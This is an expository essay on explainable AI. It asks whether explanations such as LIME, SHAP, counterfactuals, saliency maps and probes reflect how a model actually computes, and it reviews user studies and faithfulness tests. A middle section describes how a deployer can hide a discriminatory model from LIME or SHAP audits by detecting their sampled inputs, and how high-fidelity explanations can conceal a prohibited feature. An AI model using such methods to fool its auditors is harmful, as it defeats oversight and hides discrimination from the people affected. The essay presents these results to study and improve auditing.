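# Do the explanations tested in user studies reflect how a model actually reasons?

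## What does it mean for an explanation to reflect a model's reasoning, and what do user studies measure?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations such as a ranking of the input features that mattered, a few similar past cases, a set of if-then rules, or a paragraph of text. Most are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. Researchers evaluate explanations either by computing scores that need no participants or by running user studies, in which people see a model's outputs with or without an explanation and then fill in a questionnaire or carry out a task. A user study can show that an explanation makes people trust a model more or work better with it, but that doesn't establish that the explanation describes what happened inside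 the model.

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, built a loan model from a public dataset of home loan applications. The model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote to approve or reject, and was about 80 percent accurate. The researchers described applicants the model had rejected to 397 people online. The first group learned only that the company had rejected the applicant. The second group also learned that an automated system had made the decision, and saw the eleven factors it considered with the applicant's values. The third group also saw the factors ranked by importance, with credit history first, then loan amount and income, and gender last. The fourth group also saw three counterfactuals, each a change to a single factor that would have turned the rejection into an approval. On a five-point scale, the average rating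 of the system's trustworthiness rose from 3.01 in the first group to 3.10, 3.43 and 3.51 in the second, third and fourth. People's sense that they had received adequate information rose more, from 2.71 to 3.68.

The ranking persuaded people because its order seemed appropriate. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) reports a pilot for this experiment with 58 participants, one of whom called the order appropriate because credit history came first and gender last. Nothing in the ranking was false, but it came from permutation importance, a statistic about the whole model that measures roughly how much accuracy drops when one factor's values are shuffled among applicants. Every rejected applicant would therefore get the same list. If the forest rejected someone with a spotless credit history because of the size of the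 loan, that person would still read that credit history mattered most.

The model rejected the applicant by a vote among decision trees. Each tree put the applicant through a sequence of tests, such as whether income was below a threshold, and then voted, and the votes to reject prevailed. The participant in the pilot saw none of these paths and could only compare the ranking with a prior idea of how a lender ought to decide. The counterfactuals came closer to the model's reasoning because they concerned one applicant and depended on what the model would actually output, but they also leave out the paths. The experiment tested whether people feel adequately informed, so these omissions are not a fault in it. But a reader would be mistaken to take the higher ratings as a sign that the explanation got the model right. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*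 (2025), which also used a loan-approval game, found that participants made a similar leap, frequently equating "understandable" decisions with "fair" ones.

### Processing and representation

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) sorts explanations of deep neural networks by the question they answer. An explanation of processing addresses why a particular input led to a particular output. The paper compares it to a program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program took on one run. An explanation of representation addresses what information the network contains, and the paper compares it to a program's internal data structures.

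A program can store a value that it never reads on a given run, so a list of its data structures does not show what it did. Similarly, a neural network could hold information that it does not use for a given decision. Suppose a bank replaced the random forest with a neural network, and an analyst could recover the applicant's marital status from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. This would show that the network represents marital status. To learn whether marital status contributed to a rejection, the analyst would have to alter that information in the activations and see whether the decision changed.

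A model's reasoning here means the causal process inside it that turns a given input into a given output. The term does not imply that the model deliberates. Its knowledge representation is the information it encodes, whether or not a given output depends on that information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, still make this distinction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates identifying what information a model represents from explaining how the model transforms and combines that information to produce behaviour.

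Gilpin and colleagues placed two groups of methods under processing: simple proxy models that imitate the network, and salience maps that highlight the most relevant parts of an input. They placed studies of what individual layers, neurons and directions in activation space encode under representation. They classify a method by the question it addresses, and its answer may still be wrong. For example, they warn that the rules produced by rule extraction, one of the processing methods, may not be truly faithful to the network.

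User studies test a somewhat different set of explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that feature-based explanations were the most common. These rate how important each input feature is, either for one output (a local explanation) or for the model as a whole (a global one). The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Example-based explanations show similar or typical cases. Counterfactual explanations show what change in the input would alter the output, and concept-based explanations describe an output in terms of higher-level notions such as objects or shapes. Some studies used rules, or models simple enough to inspect directly.

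In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a list for the whole field that also includes data attribution, which traces outputs back to training examples, mechanistic interpretability, and chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The range used in practice is narrower. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned about a recent project, 70.6 percent had used feature attribution. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that most user studies used simple models.

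### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to write one for each of the model's decisions. Its explanations may be plausible, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's computation. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the attached explanation shows how the model arrived at the prediction.

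Fidelity applies when the explanation is itself a model, such as a small decision tree built to imitate a neural network. If f is the original model and g the explanatory one, fidelity is the share of test inputs x for which g(x) = f(x). It is easy to compute, which makes it an attractive stand-in for faithfulness, but it compares only the models' outputs.

A recent experiment illustrates the difference between these properties using a model that follows a one-line rule. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) wrote a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed eight of its predictions to 83 participants, with varying amounts of supporting information. This included where the model came from, its accuracy of 93.7 percent, charts of the candidate's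 scores and short profiles of similar candidates, all of which was correct but didn't reveal the rule. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. Their score on the trust scale averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. When asked what drove the predictions, three participants gave partly correct answers and none gave a fully correct one.

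A high fidelity score would not have helped them. A rival explanation, "this model passes everyone", leaves out race and gender, the only two inputs the model uses, and we can calculate its minimum fidelity from the accuracy figures that Correll and colleagues give. Passing everyone would have been right for 94.8 percent of candidates, so 5.2 percent failed. Predicting failure for Black men, as the model does, lowers accuracy to 93.7 percent, so the Black men who passed outnumber those who failed by 1.1 percent of all candidates. At most 5.2 percent of candidates can be Black men who failed, so at most 6.3 percent can be Black men who passed, and at most 11.5 percent can be Black men in total. The rule and the model disagree only on Black men, so they agree on at least 88 percent of candidates.

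### Why nobody can simply read off the reasoning

Correll and colleagues knew their model's reasoning because they had written it. A trained neural network's reasoning is harder to know, most obviously because of the network's size. ResNet, a standard image classifier that Gilpin and colleagues use as an example, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some ten billion operations to classify a single picture. A list of all those operations would be a complete explanation, but no one could understand it. Any explanation a person can follow has to leave out most of the computation. Gilpin and colleagues relay a warning that, because people prefer simpler descriptions, researchers who choose what to leave out by optimising for human ratings may end up with persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

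The less obvious difficulty is that checking an explanation against the reasoning requires some way to say when two reasoning processes are the same, and the field has no agreed one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers who test faithfulness rely on three working assumptions, often without stating them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
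- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Jacovi and Goldberg set these out without endorsing them, and later experiments count against the first. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of hidden units with those that a different input would have caused, and searched for the smallest group of units whose replacement switched the network's answer to the other input's answer more than 90 percent of the time. Two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models with the same architecture and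 training recipe but different random seeds also varied in how many components carried the answer to a simple grammatical task. So a test based only on outputs, such as fidelity, cannot by itself establish that an explanation has the right mechanism.

Examining a model's internals helps, but it may not yield a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to enumerate candidate explanations and test each one by the field's own criteria. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single subnetwork often had several valid interpretations. Two incompatible algorithms both scored perfectly on a test that changes internal states and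 checks whether the network and the algorithm respond alike. If these criteria can't identify a single explanation for six hidden neurons, it seems optimistic to expect a unique, human-readable explanation of a large model's reasoning.

Researchers can still test particular claims about a model's reasoning when the full account is out of reach. He and colleagues also audited claims about the internal circuits of seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 by intervening in the running models. The two results are compatible because a typical claim is that some set of components, up to a stated size, carries a certain piece of information to the output. That can be true while several rival accounts of the rest remain possible.

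Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar position by starting from explanations. An explanation that people can use is an approximation, so there will always be inputs on which it does not match the model, and anyone determined to prove a method unfaithful will find a counterexample. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks or regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use. They also hold that people's judgement of an explanation cannot determine how faithful it is, because a person able to tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

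### What user studies measure

Few papers on explainable AI include user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, 0.7 percent of the total, contained one. The search misses user studies that aren't mentioned in the title or abstract, so the true share is probably higher, but Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many would be only 7 percent. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, and thirteen did not report how many people took part.

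Moshkovitz and colleagues found a higher figure in a narrower set of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer fixed questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own 88 percent of the time in a small sample. By this count, 11 percent of the papers included a user study and 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, so at most 11 percent did both.

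Rong and colleagues surveyed the minority of papers that did test explanations on people, covering roughly five years of conferences in machine learning and human-computer interaction. They sorted what the 97 papers measured into four outcomes: trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. Understanding includes both what people believe they understand and what they can show they understand.

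| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Effect compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Questionnaires; how often people go along with the model's decisions | Rises in about half the studies |
| Subjective understanding | Agreement with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm" | Usually rises |
| Objective understanding | Tasks that test what people know about the model's behaviour | Mixed |
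| Usability | Ratings of workload, helpfulness, satisfaction and ease of use; success at finding errors or biases | Mixed |
| Joint human-AI performance | Accuracy or speed of people who decide with the model's help | Rises in many studies, often with feature-based explanations of text; no gain in others |

The most consistent finding is that explanations make people feel they understand a model better. A survey by Rong and colleagues lists eight papers in which explanations raised this subjective understanding and three in which they did not. The effect also appears in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), where 128 participants rated their understanding at 3.96 out of 5 with an explanation and 3.61 without, and their trust at 4.01 and 3.76. The survey's results on trust are more divided, with eight papers that found an increase and six that could not confirm one.

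Objective understanding is harder to improve. Researchers measure it with proxy tasks, which are simplified and stand in for the real use of an explanation. In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how changing the input would change the output. In other tasks, they name the features the model uses or predict when it will be wrong. Saliency maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier in one experiment. But Hase and Bansal tested several kinds of explanation and found that only LIME helped, and only on tabular data.

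People's reports of their understanding or trust often don't match what they do. Rong and colleagues describe work by Chromik and colleagues in which participants rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. In other studies, people who said they trusted a model did not follow its suggestions. A rise in self-reported understanding is therefore weak evidence of what participants understand, and even weaker evidence about the model.

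The measures differ in how close they come to the model's reasoning. Ratings of trust, satisfaction or understanding measure participants' own impressions. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's outputs, so success shows that they understand its behaviour but not necessarily its reasoning. Researchers come closest when they ask participants which features the model uses, or test whether participants can find a known bias. Scoring these answers requires independent knowledge of the model, and is easiest for a linear model with visible weights or a one-line rule like the one in the bar exam study.

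Joint performance can mislead as a test of whether explanations reflect a model's reasoning, though it looks like the most practical one. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a fictional system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more sensible, so they accept the correct outputs, doubt the incorrect ones and make better decisions. The system is useful, but every highlight misrepresents what the classifier relied on. More generally, better joint performance shows that explanations tend to look more plausible when the model is right.

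Rong and colleagues write that every explanation should pass automatic tests of faithfulness before participants see it, and that most experiments have not checked this thoroughly. Without the check, a study may measure only a placebo effect. Yet when they relate their four outcomes to the model, they write that the functions these outcomes cover "mainly tie to the models' reasoning and knowledge representation". They leave generalisation and robustness, roughly whether a model performs well on new inputs and under disturbance, to future user studies.

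The phrase describes the survey's categories; the survey did not measure reasoning or knowledge representation. It also puts the two under one heading, though Gilpin and colleagues had separated them. Grouping them would be harmless if a model's outputs always depended on all the information inside it. An analyst who found marital status encoded in the bank's network would then have learned something about why it rejected people. But if the network can contain information it doesn't use, an explanation can be right about what the network contains and still give a rejected applicant the wrong reason. None of the questionnaires in the 97 papers could detect that error.

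## What do feature, example and counterfactual explanations show about a model's computation?

An explanation of a rejected loan has to give the correct reason for that particular rejection. The ranking in the loan experiment could not do this, because every applicant received the same list. LIME and SHAP produce a separate list for each output, and a counterfactual also concerns a single case. These methods mostly work without looking inside the model. They alter the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Saliency maps also use the network's parameters. Both kinds are still in use. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes saliency maps and Grad-CAM in medical imaging and counterfactual explanations in metabolic health.

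### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose a classifier has rated a product review as positive. LIME explains the rating in four steps:

1. It makes thousands of variants of the review, each with a random selection of words deleted. For an image, it greys out random patches of similar pixels.
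2. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the outputs.
3. It weights each variant by its closeness to the original review.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words present, using no more than a set number of words.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

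Here f is the classifier, x is the original review, z is a variant, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words the variant keeps. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between z and x. Ω(g) penalises complexity in g, and for text it rules out any g that uses more than the set number of words.

LIME never examines the classifier's parameters, so it works with any model. A large weight on "great" means that the output tended to fall when similar versions of the text lacked the word. It doesn't show what the classifier did with the word, or whether the classifier first combined it with other words. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the model relies on a property of the whole picture. They also note that no linear model will fit if the classifier's output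 is highly nonlinear even close to the input being explained. LIME creates its variants by deleting words or patches at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling adds uncertainty to the explanation.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. If F is the set of features, the share of feature i is

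φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

The quantity v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The bracket is the change in that expectation when we also learn feature i. This change can depend on which features we already knew, so the formula averages it over every order in which we could learn them.

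Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties. The shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also report that, in user studies, SHAP agreed with human intuition better than several rival methods did, which is evidence of plausibility. Calculating the shares exactly requires every subset of the features, so software usually estimates them. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, fits a linear model as LIME does but with different weights.

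The three properties make SHAP a principled way to divide up an output, but they don't ensure that the shares reflect how the model computed it. For example, suppose two lending models use only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have a clean credit record. Half of all applicants have a steady job and half have a clean record, and the two are independent.

| Applicant | Points model | Matching model |
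|---|---|---|
| Steady job, clean record | 1 | 1 |
| Steady job, poor record | 0.5 | 0 |
| No steady job, clean record | 0.5 | 0 |
| No steady job, poor record | 0 | 1 |

The points model gives half a point for having a job and half a point for having a clean record. The matching model approves applicants who have both or neither, which is absurd. Both models have an average output of 0.5, and both give 1 to an applicant with a job and a clean record. In the points model, learning that this applicant has a job raises the expected output by 0.25, whether we learn it before or after the record. In the matching model, learning about the job first changes nothing, while learning about it second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so the average increase over the two orders is also 0.25. The same holds for the record. SHAP would therefore explain both models' outputs for this applicant identically,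 with 0.25 for the job and 0.25 for the record, even though only the points model is sensible.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. It minimises the distance between the original input x and an altered input x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to search. If the features are categories, a program can try every combination of values. For example, a model that predicts "student" for someone aged 10 to 16 may predict another occupation when the age group becomes 35 to 48. If the features are continuous, the program can minimise the distance plus a multiple of the probability that the model still gives its original answer. Researchers judge the results by validity, the share of altered inputs that change the output,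 and proximity, the average distance from the original.

A valid counterfactual is stronger evidence than a LIME weight, because someone has run the model on that exact input and seen the output change. But it is only one comparison. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, losing a steady job turns the approval above into a rejection under both the points model and the matching model, so the applicant can't tell from the counterfactual which one made the decision. Many other equally small changes may also reverse the decision, and the method shows only the few it found.

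Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the present one. If the system finds them by comparing inputs, the choice does not depend on the model's computation. If it compares activations, it picks cases that the network represents as similar, but the output may depend on only part of that representation. Either way, the reader has to guess which shared feature mattered. In the bar exam experiment, the candidate profiles were accurate, but nobody who saw them worked out the full rule. Ge and colleagues' test of faithfulness does not cover example-based methods because it requires an explanation that names features.

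### Perfect fidelity to the wrong feature

A wrong explanation can have high fidelity when features occur together. Suppose a model decides by feature P alone, such as an applicant's race, and outputs "yes" whenever P is present. In all 100 known cases, another feature, A, such as the applicant's postcode, is present exactly when P is. The explanation "the output is yes when A is present" matches the model in all 100 cases, so its fidelity is 1.

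Now A and P agree in only 60 of 100 new cases. The model still follows P, so the explanation matches the model in 60 cases, and the explanation's fidelity is 0.60. Neither the model nor the explanation has changed. The explanation named the wrong feature from the start, but none of the first 100 cases could show the mistake.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) also proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. In the proof, x₁ is drawn from a normal distribution and x₂ always equals x₁. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. They always agree on data from this distribution, so fidelity is exactly 1, although the explanation omits the only feature the model uses. If people consider x₂ unacceptable and approve of x₁, the explanation makes an unacceptable model look acceptable.

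This theorem only requires one contrived case, but a second theorem covers more realistic cases, showing that a misleading explanation exists whenever the permitted features are nearly enough to reconstruct the prohibited ones and a simple explanation can exploit this. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built an example from records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, using a model that relied on race and gender. They wrote three rule-based explanations of the model, with fidelities of 97.3, 98.9 and 98.2 percent, and only the one at 98.9 percent mentioned race and gender. An auditor who compared these scores would have little reason to reject the other two. Those two also led most of the law students who saw them to trust the model.

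LIME can do better than this on the example with P and A because it deletes features separately. Some of its variants contain A but not P, and the model's outputs on those variants show that A makes no difference, so LIME's linear model gives A a weight of zero.

SHAP values depend on how the software fills in features treated as unknown. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, which respects the correlations in the data. Suppose P is present in half of the known cases. The average output is then 0.5, and learning that A is present raises the expected output to 1, because A has always come with P. Learning that P is present does the same, so each feature gets a share of 0.25, and A receives half the credit for an output it did not affect. To simplify the calculation, much software assumes that features are independent. Learning about A then doesn't change the expected output,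 and P gets the whole 0.5. Counterfactuals involve the same choice. A search that can change A and P separately will show that only P matters, but one restricted to realistic cases has to change them together, so its results can't show which one matters.

These methods find the right feature by running the model on a combination that nobody has observed, A without P. This is reasonable for finding out what the model depends on, but the evidence then comes from inputs on which the model may behave differently than it does in use.

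### Models that behave differently on sampled inputs

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) turned this weakness into an attack. In its scenario, a company wants to deploy a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. The variants these methods generate look unlike real records, so an ordinary classifier can learn to recognise them. The company uses such a classifier to apply the discriminatory model to inputs that look real and a harmless model to inputs that look like variants.

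One of their tests used COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The discriminatory model labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise. The harmless model relied on a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set. For one of them, the weight on race went from −0.42 before the attack to 0.0 after it. The attack worked less well on SHAP, but race still dropped from first place for 84 percent of defendants. On real records, the system's decisions still matched the discriminatory model's every time in the version built against LIME, and 91 percent of the time in the version built against SHAP.

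The attack on LIME needs a fairly accurate detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above about 0.8. The attack on SHAP starts to work with a less accurate detector, but hides the bias completely only when the detector is very accurate. Researchers have continued to work on defences, with *SHLIME* (2025) a recent attempt. Few companies may go to the trouble of such an attack, but the experiment also matters for models that aren't designed to deceive. LIME and SHAP get much of their evidence from inputs unlike any in the model's training data, and training gives no particular reason to expect sensible outputs for such inputs.

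Tests of faithfulness can have the same problem. Researchers often check an attribution by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. In an example from Ge and colleagues, two sentences differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and a classifier rates the first positive and the second negative. The last word is the correct explanation for both ratings, but deleting it makes the sentences identical, so the classifier has to give them the same rating. One sentence therefore keeps its original rating, and the test counts a correct explanation as a failure. The shortened sentence may also be unlike anything in the training data. Ge and colleagues propose replacing the named features with the nearest values that change the output, and scoring the explanation by validity divided by proximity. On several datasets, using logistic regression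 models whose weights supplied the true answers, this score correlated best with those answers.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation checks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output. The simplest version is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class and x is the image. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM instead uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are grids of numbers that represent where the network detected various patterns in the image. It computes the gradient of S with respect to these maps, uses the gradients to weight the maps, and adds the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.

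Both methods run backwards through the network, so they depend on its parameters. Gilpin and colleagues contrast them with occlusion, an older technique that covers one part of the image at a time and reruns the network. The gradient is faster, but it can miss important information flowing through the network. For instance, if a network is so certain of a class that small changes to a pixel make no difference, that pixel's gradient is near zero even if the certainty came from that pixel. Some methods adjust the gradient to deal with such problems. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.

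A saliency map may not depend on what a network has learned, even if the method that produces it has access to the network's parameters. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the data test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. A map that looks the same for both networks can't explain what the properly trained one learned about how images relate to their labels.

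The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result when the researchers randomised many of the network's layers. In the map for a picture of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible, but the numbers had changed a great deal because positive and negative values swapped almost as soon as the randomisation began. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the image, so part of what people see in the map is the original picture. This matters for user studies because participants judge the maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues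 warn that an analyst could easily mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

Later work has refined this result. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two of the affected methods so that the outline of the object largely disappears when the weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomised parameters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the methods that failed had scored well on the field's other metrics.

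The checks have since become a routine step for new methods, but a pass is easy to overinterpret. Failing them shows that a map can't be faithful, but passing them doesn't show that it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to the maps of a new image classifier, found that they changed substantially, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But a program that turned a network's weights into a random pattern would also produce a different map whenever the weights changed, and would pass both tests.

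### What an attribution implies about behaviour

On a modest reading, all these methods describe how a model's output responds to its input, not the mechanism that produces the output. Even this reading can be too generous for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied two questions that people commonly use attributions to answer: whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds to the feature at all.

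Their main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem shows that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when using the attribution alone to tell apart two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling.

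For example, when a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average output. If a lending model uses only income, and gives one applicant 0.6 when the average is 0.5, the attribution of income is +0.1. But around that applicant's income, the model's output might rise, stay flat or fall as income increases. The attribution correctly compares the applicant with the average, but it doesn't show whether earning more would help, which is probably what the applicant wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this in their proof. For any local behaviour and any attribution, they construct a model that has both by adjusting its output far from the applicant.

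The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training may not produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections, and shifted individual features by up to 10 percent of their range to find the true answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method tested was close to guessing. The image test is demanding because it treats each pixel as a feature, whereas people usually look at regions.

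Their simpler alternative is to decide exactly what you want to know and run the model enough times to find out. For example, an analyst may want to check whether a watermark of ten pixels affects a model's output. If the output can't change faster than the input, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of real effects without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits narrow questions. It also answers only questions about behaviour, so an analyst who learns that the watermark matters still doesn't know how the network processes it.

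### Where the methods succeed

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, claim less for it than some of its users expect. They ask that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input, and they accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful without being a complete description of the model. LIME did well by that standard on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the words the models actually used, while a rival method based on gradients recovered far fewer.

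This is direct but limited evidence of faithfulness. A decision tree might test for "excellent" first and for "boring" only when "excellent" is absent. LIME would list both words with a weight for each, but it would not show the order of the tests, which is part of how the tree reaches its answer. The models were also far simpler than those people usually need explained, which may be why LIME looks better here than in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. Those experiments also used a more demanding test, whether an explanation shows how the output changes when a feature does. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they studied recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. They also proved that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change.

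A list of influential features can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. This is a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal the problem, but on websites about the same two subjects the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 percent.

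The researchers then built a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies based on snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students suggested snow as a possible feature, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 suggested snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The students' new belief was correct in this case, which the researchers knew because they had chosen the training pictures to produce the flaw.

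The more recent *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) removes some of the guesswork from such summaries. Brom studied models that receive a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. For single decisions, he treated the words as players in an exact coalition game, the setting SHAP comes from, and asked whether a small change to the text could overturn the decision. For short inputs, the effects of single words and pairs of words were enough. Pairs matter when evidence is redundant. If either of two words is enough to produce the answer, deleting one changes nothing, so a list of single-word effects would suggest that neither is important.

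Brom also found that an explanation of why the model preferred one option held only for the list of options on which he computed it. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but did not help to pick out the faithful explanations, since its correlation with faithfulness was never stronger than 0.38. One of the models, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and under that rounding no method he tested gave reliable error margins for the effect of a word. Jev is available only through an online interface, and its vendor has not published its architecture, size or training data. Brom could still establish how its answers depended on the words, because that analysis requires only its outputs.

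## Do concept explanations and probes show what a model knows or what it uses?

Concept explanations and probes describe a model's activations. For example, an analyst might report that one unit of an image classifier responds to dog faces. Like marital status in the bank's network, such information may not affect a given output, so researchers need separate methods to find it and to test whether the model uses it.

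### How researchers find information in activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. To probe the bank's network for marital status, an analyst would run it on thousands of past applicants, record the activations h at one layer, and train the probe to predict each applicant's marital status from h alone, leaving the network unchanged. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes w · h + b and predicts "married" if the result is positive. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. If the probe is accurate on new applicants, the analyst can conclude that marital status is recoverable from that layer.

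Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a test of how a concept affects the output. The analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations from those of random pictures. The concept activation vector is the direction v that separates the two groups. The analyst then takes the gradient of the network's score S for a class, such as zebra, with respect to the activations h. If ∇S(h) · v is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score. The usual summary is the share of zebra pictures for which this is true. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a high share is some evidence that the network uses the concept. But v may point towards something else that often appeared with stripes in the collected pictures, such as grass, and the gradient only describes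 the effect of very small changes.

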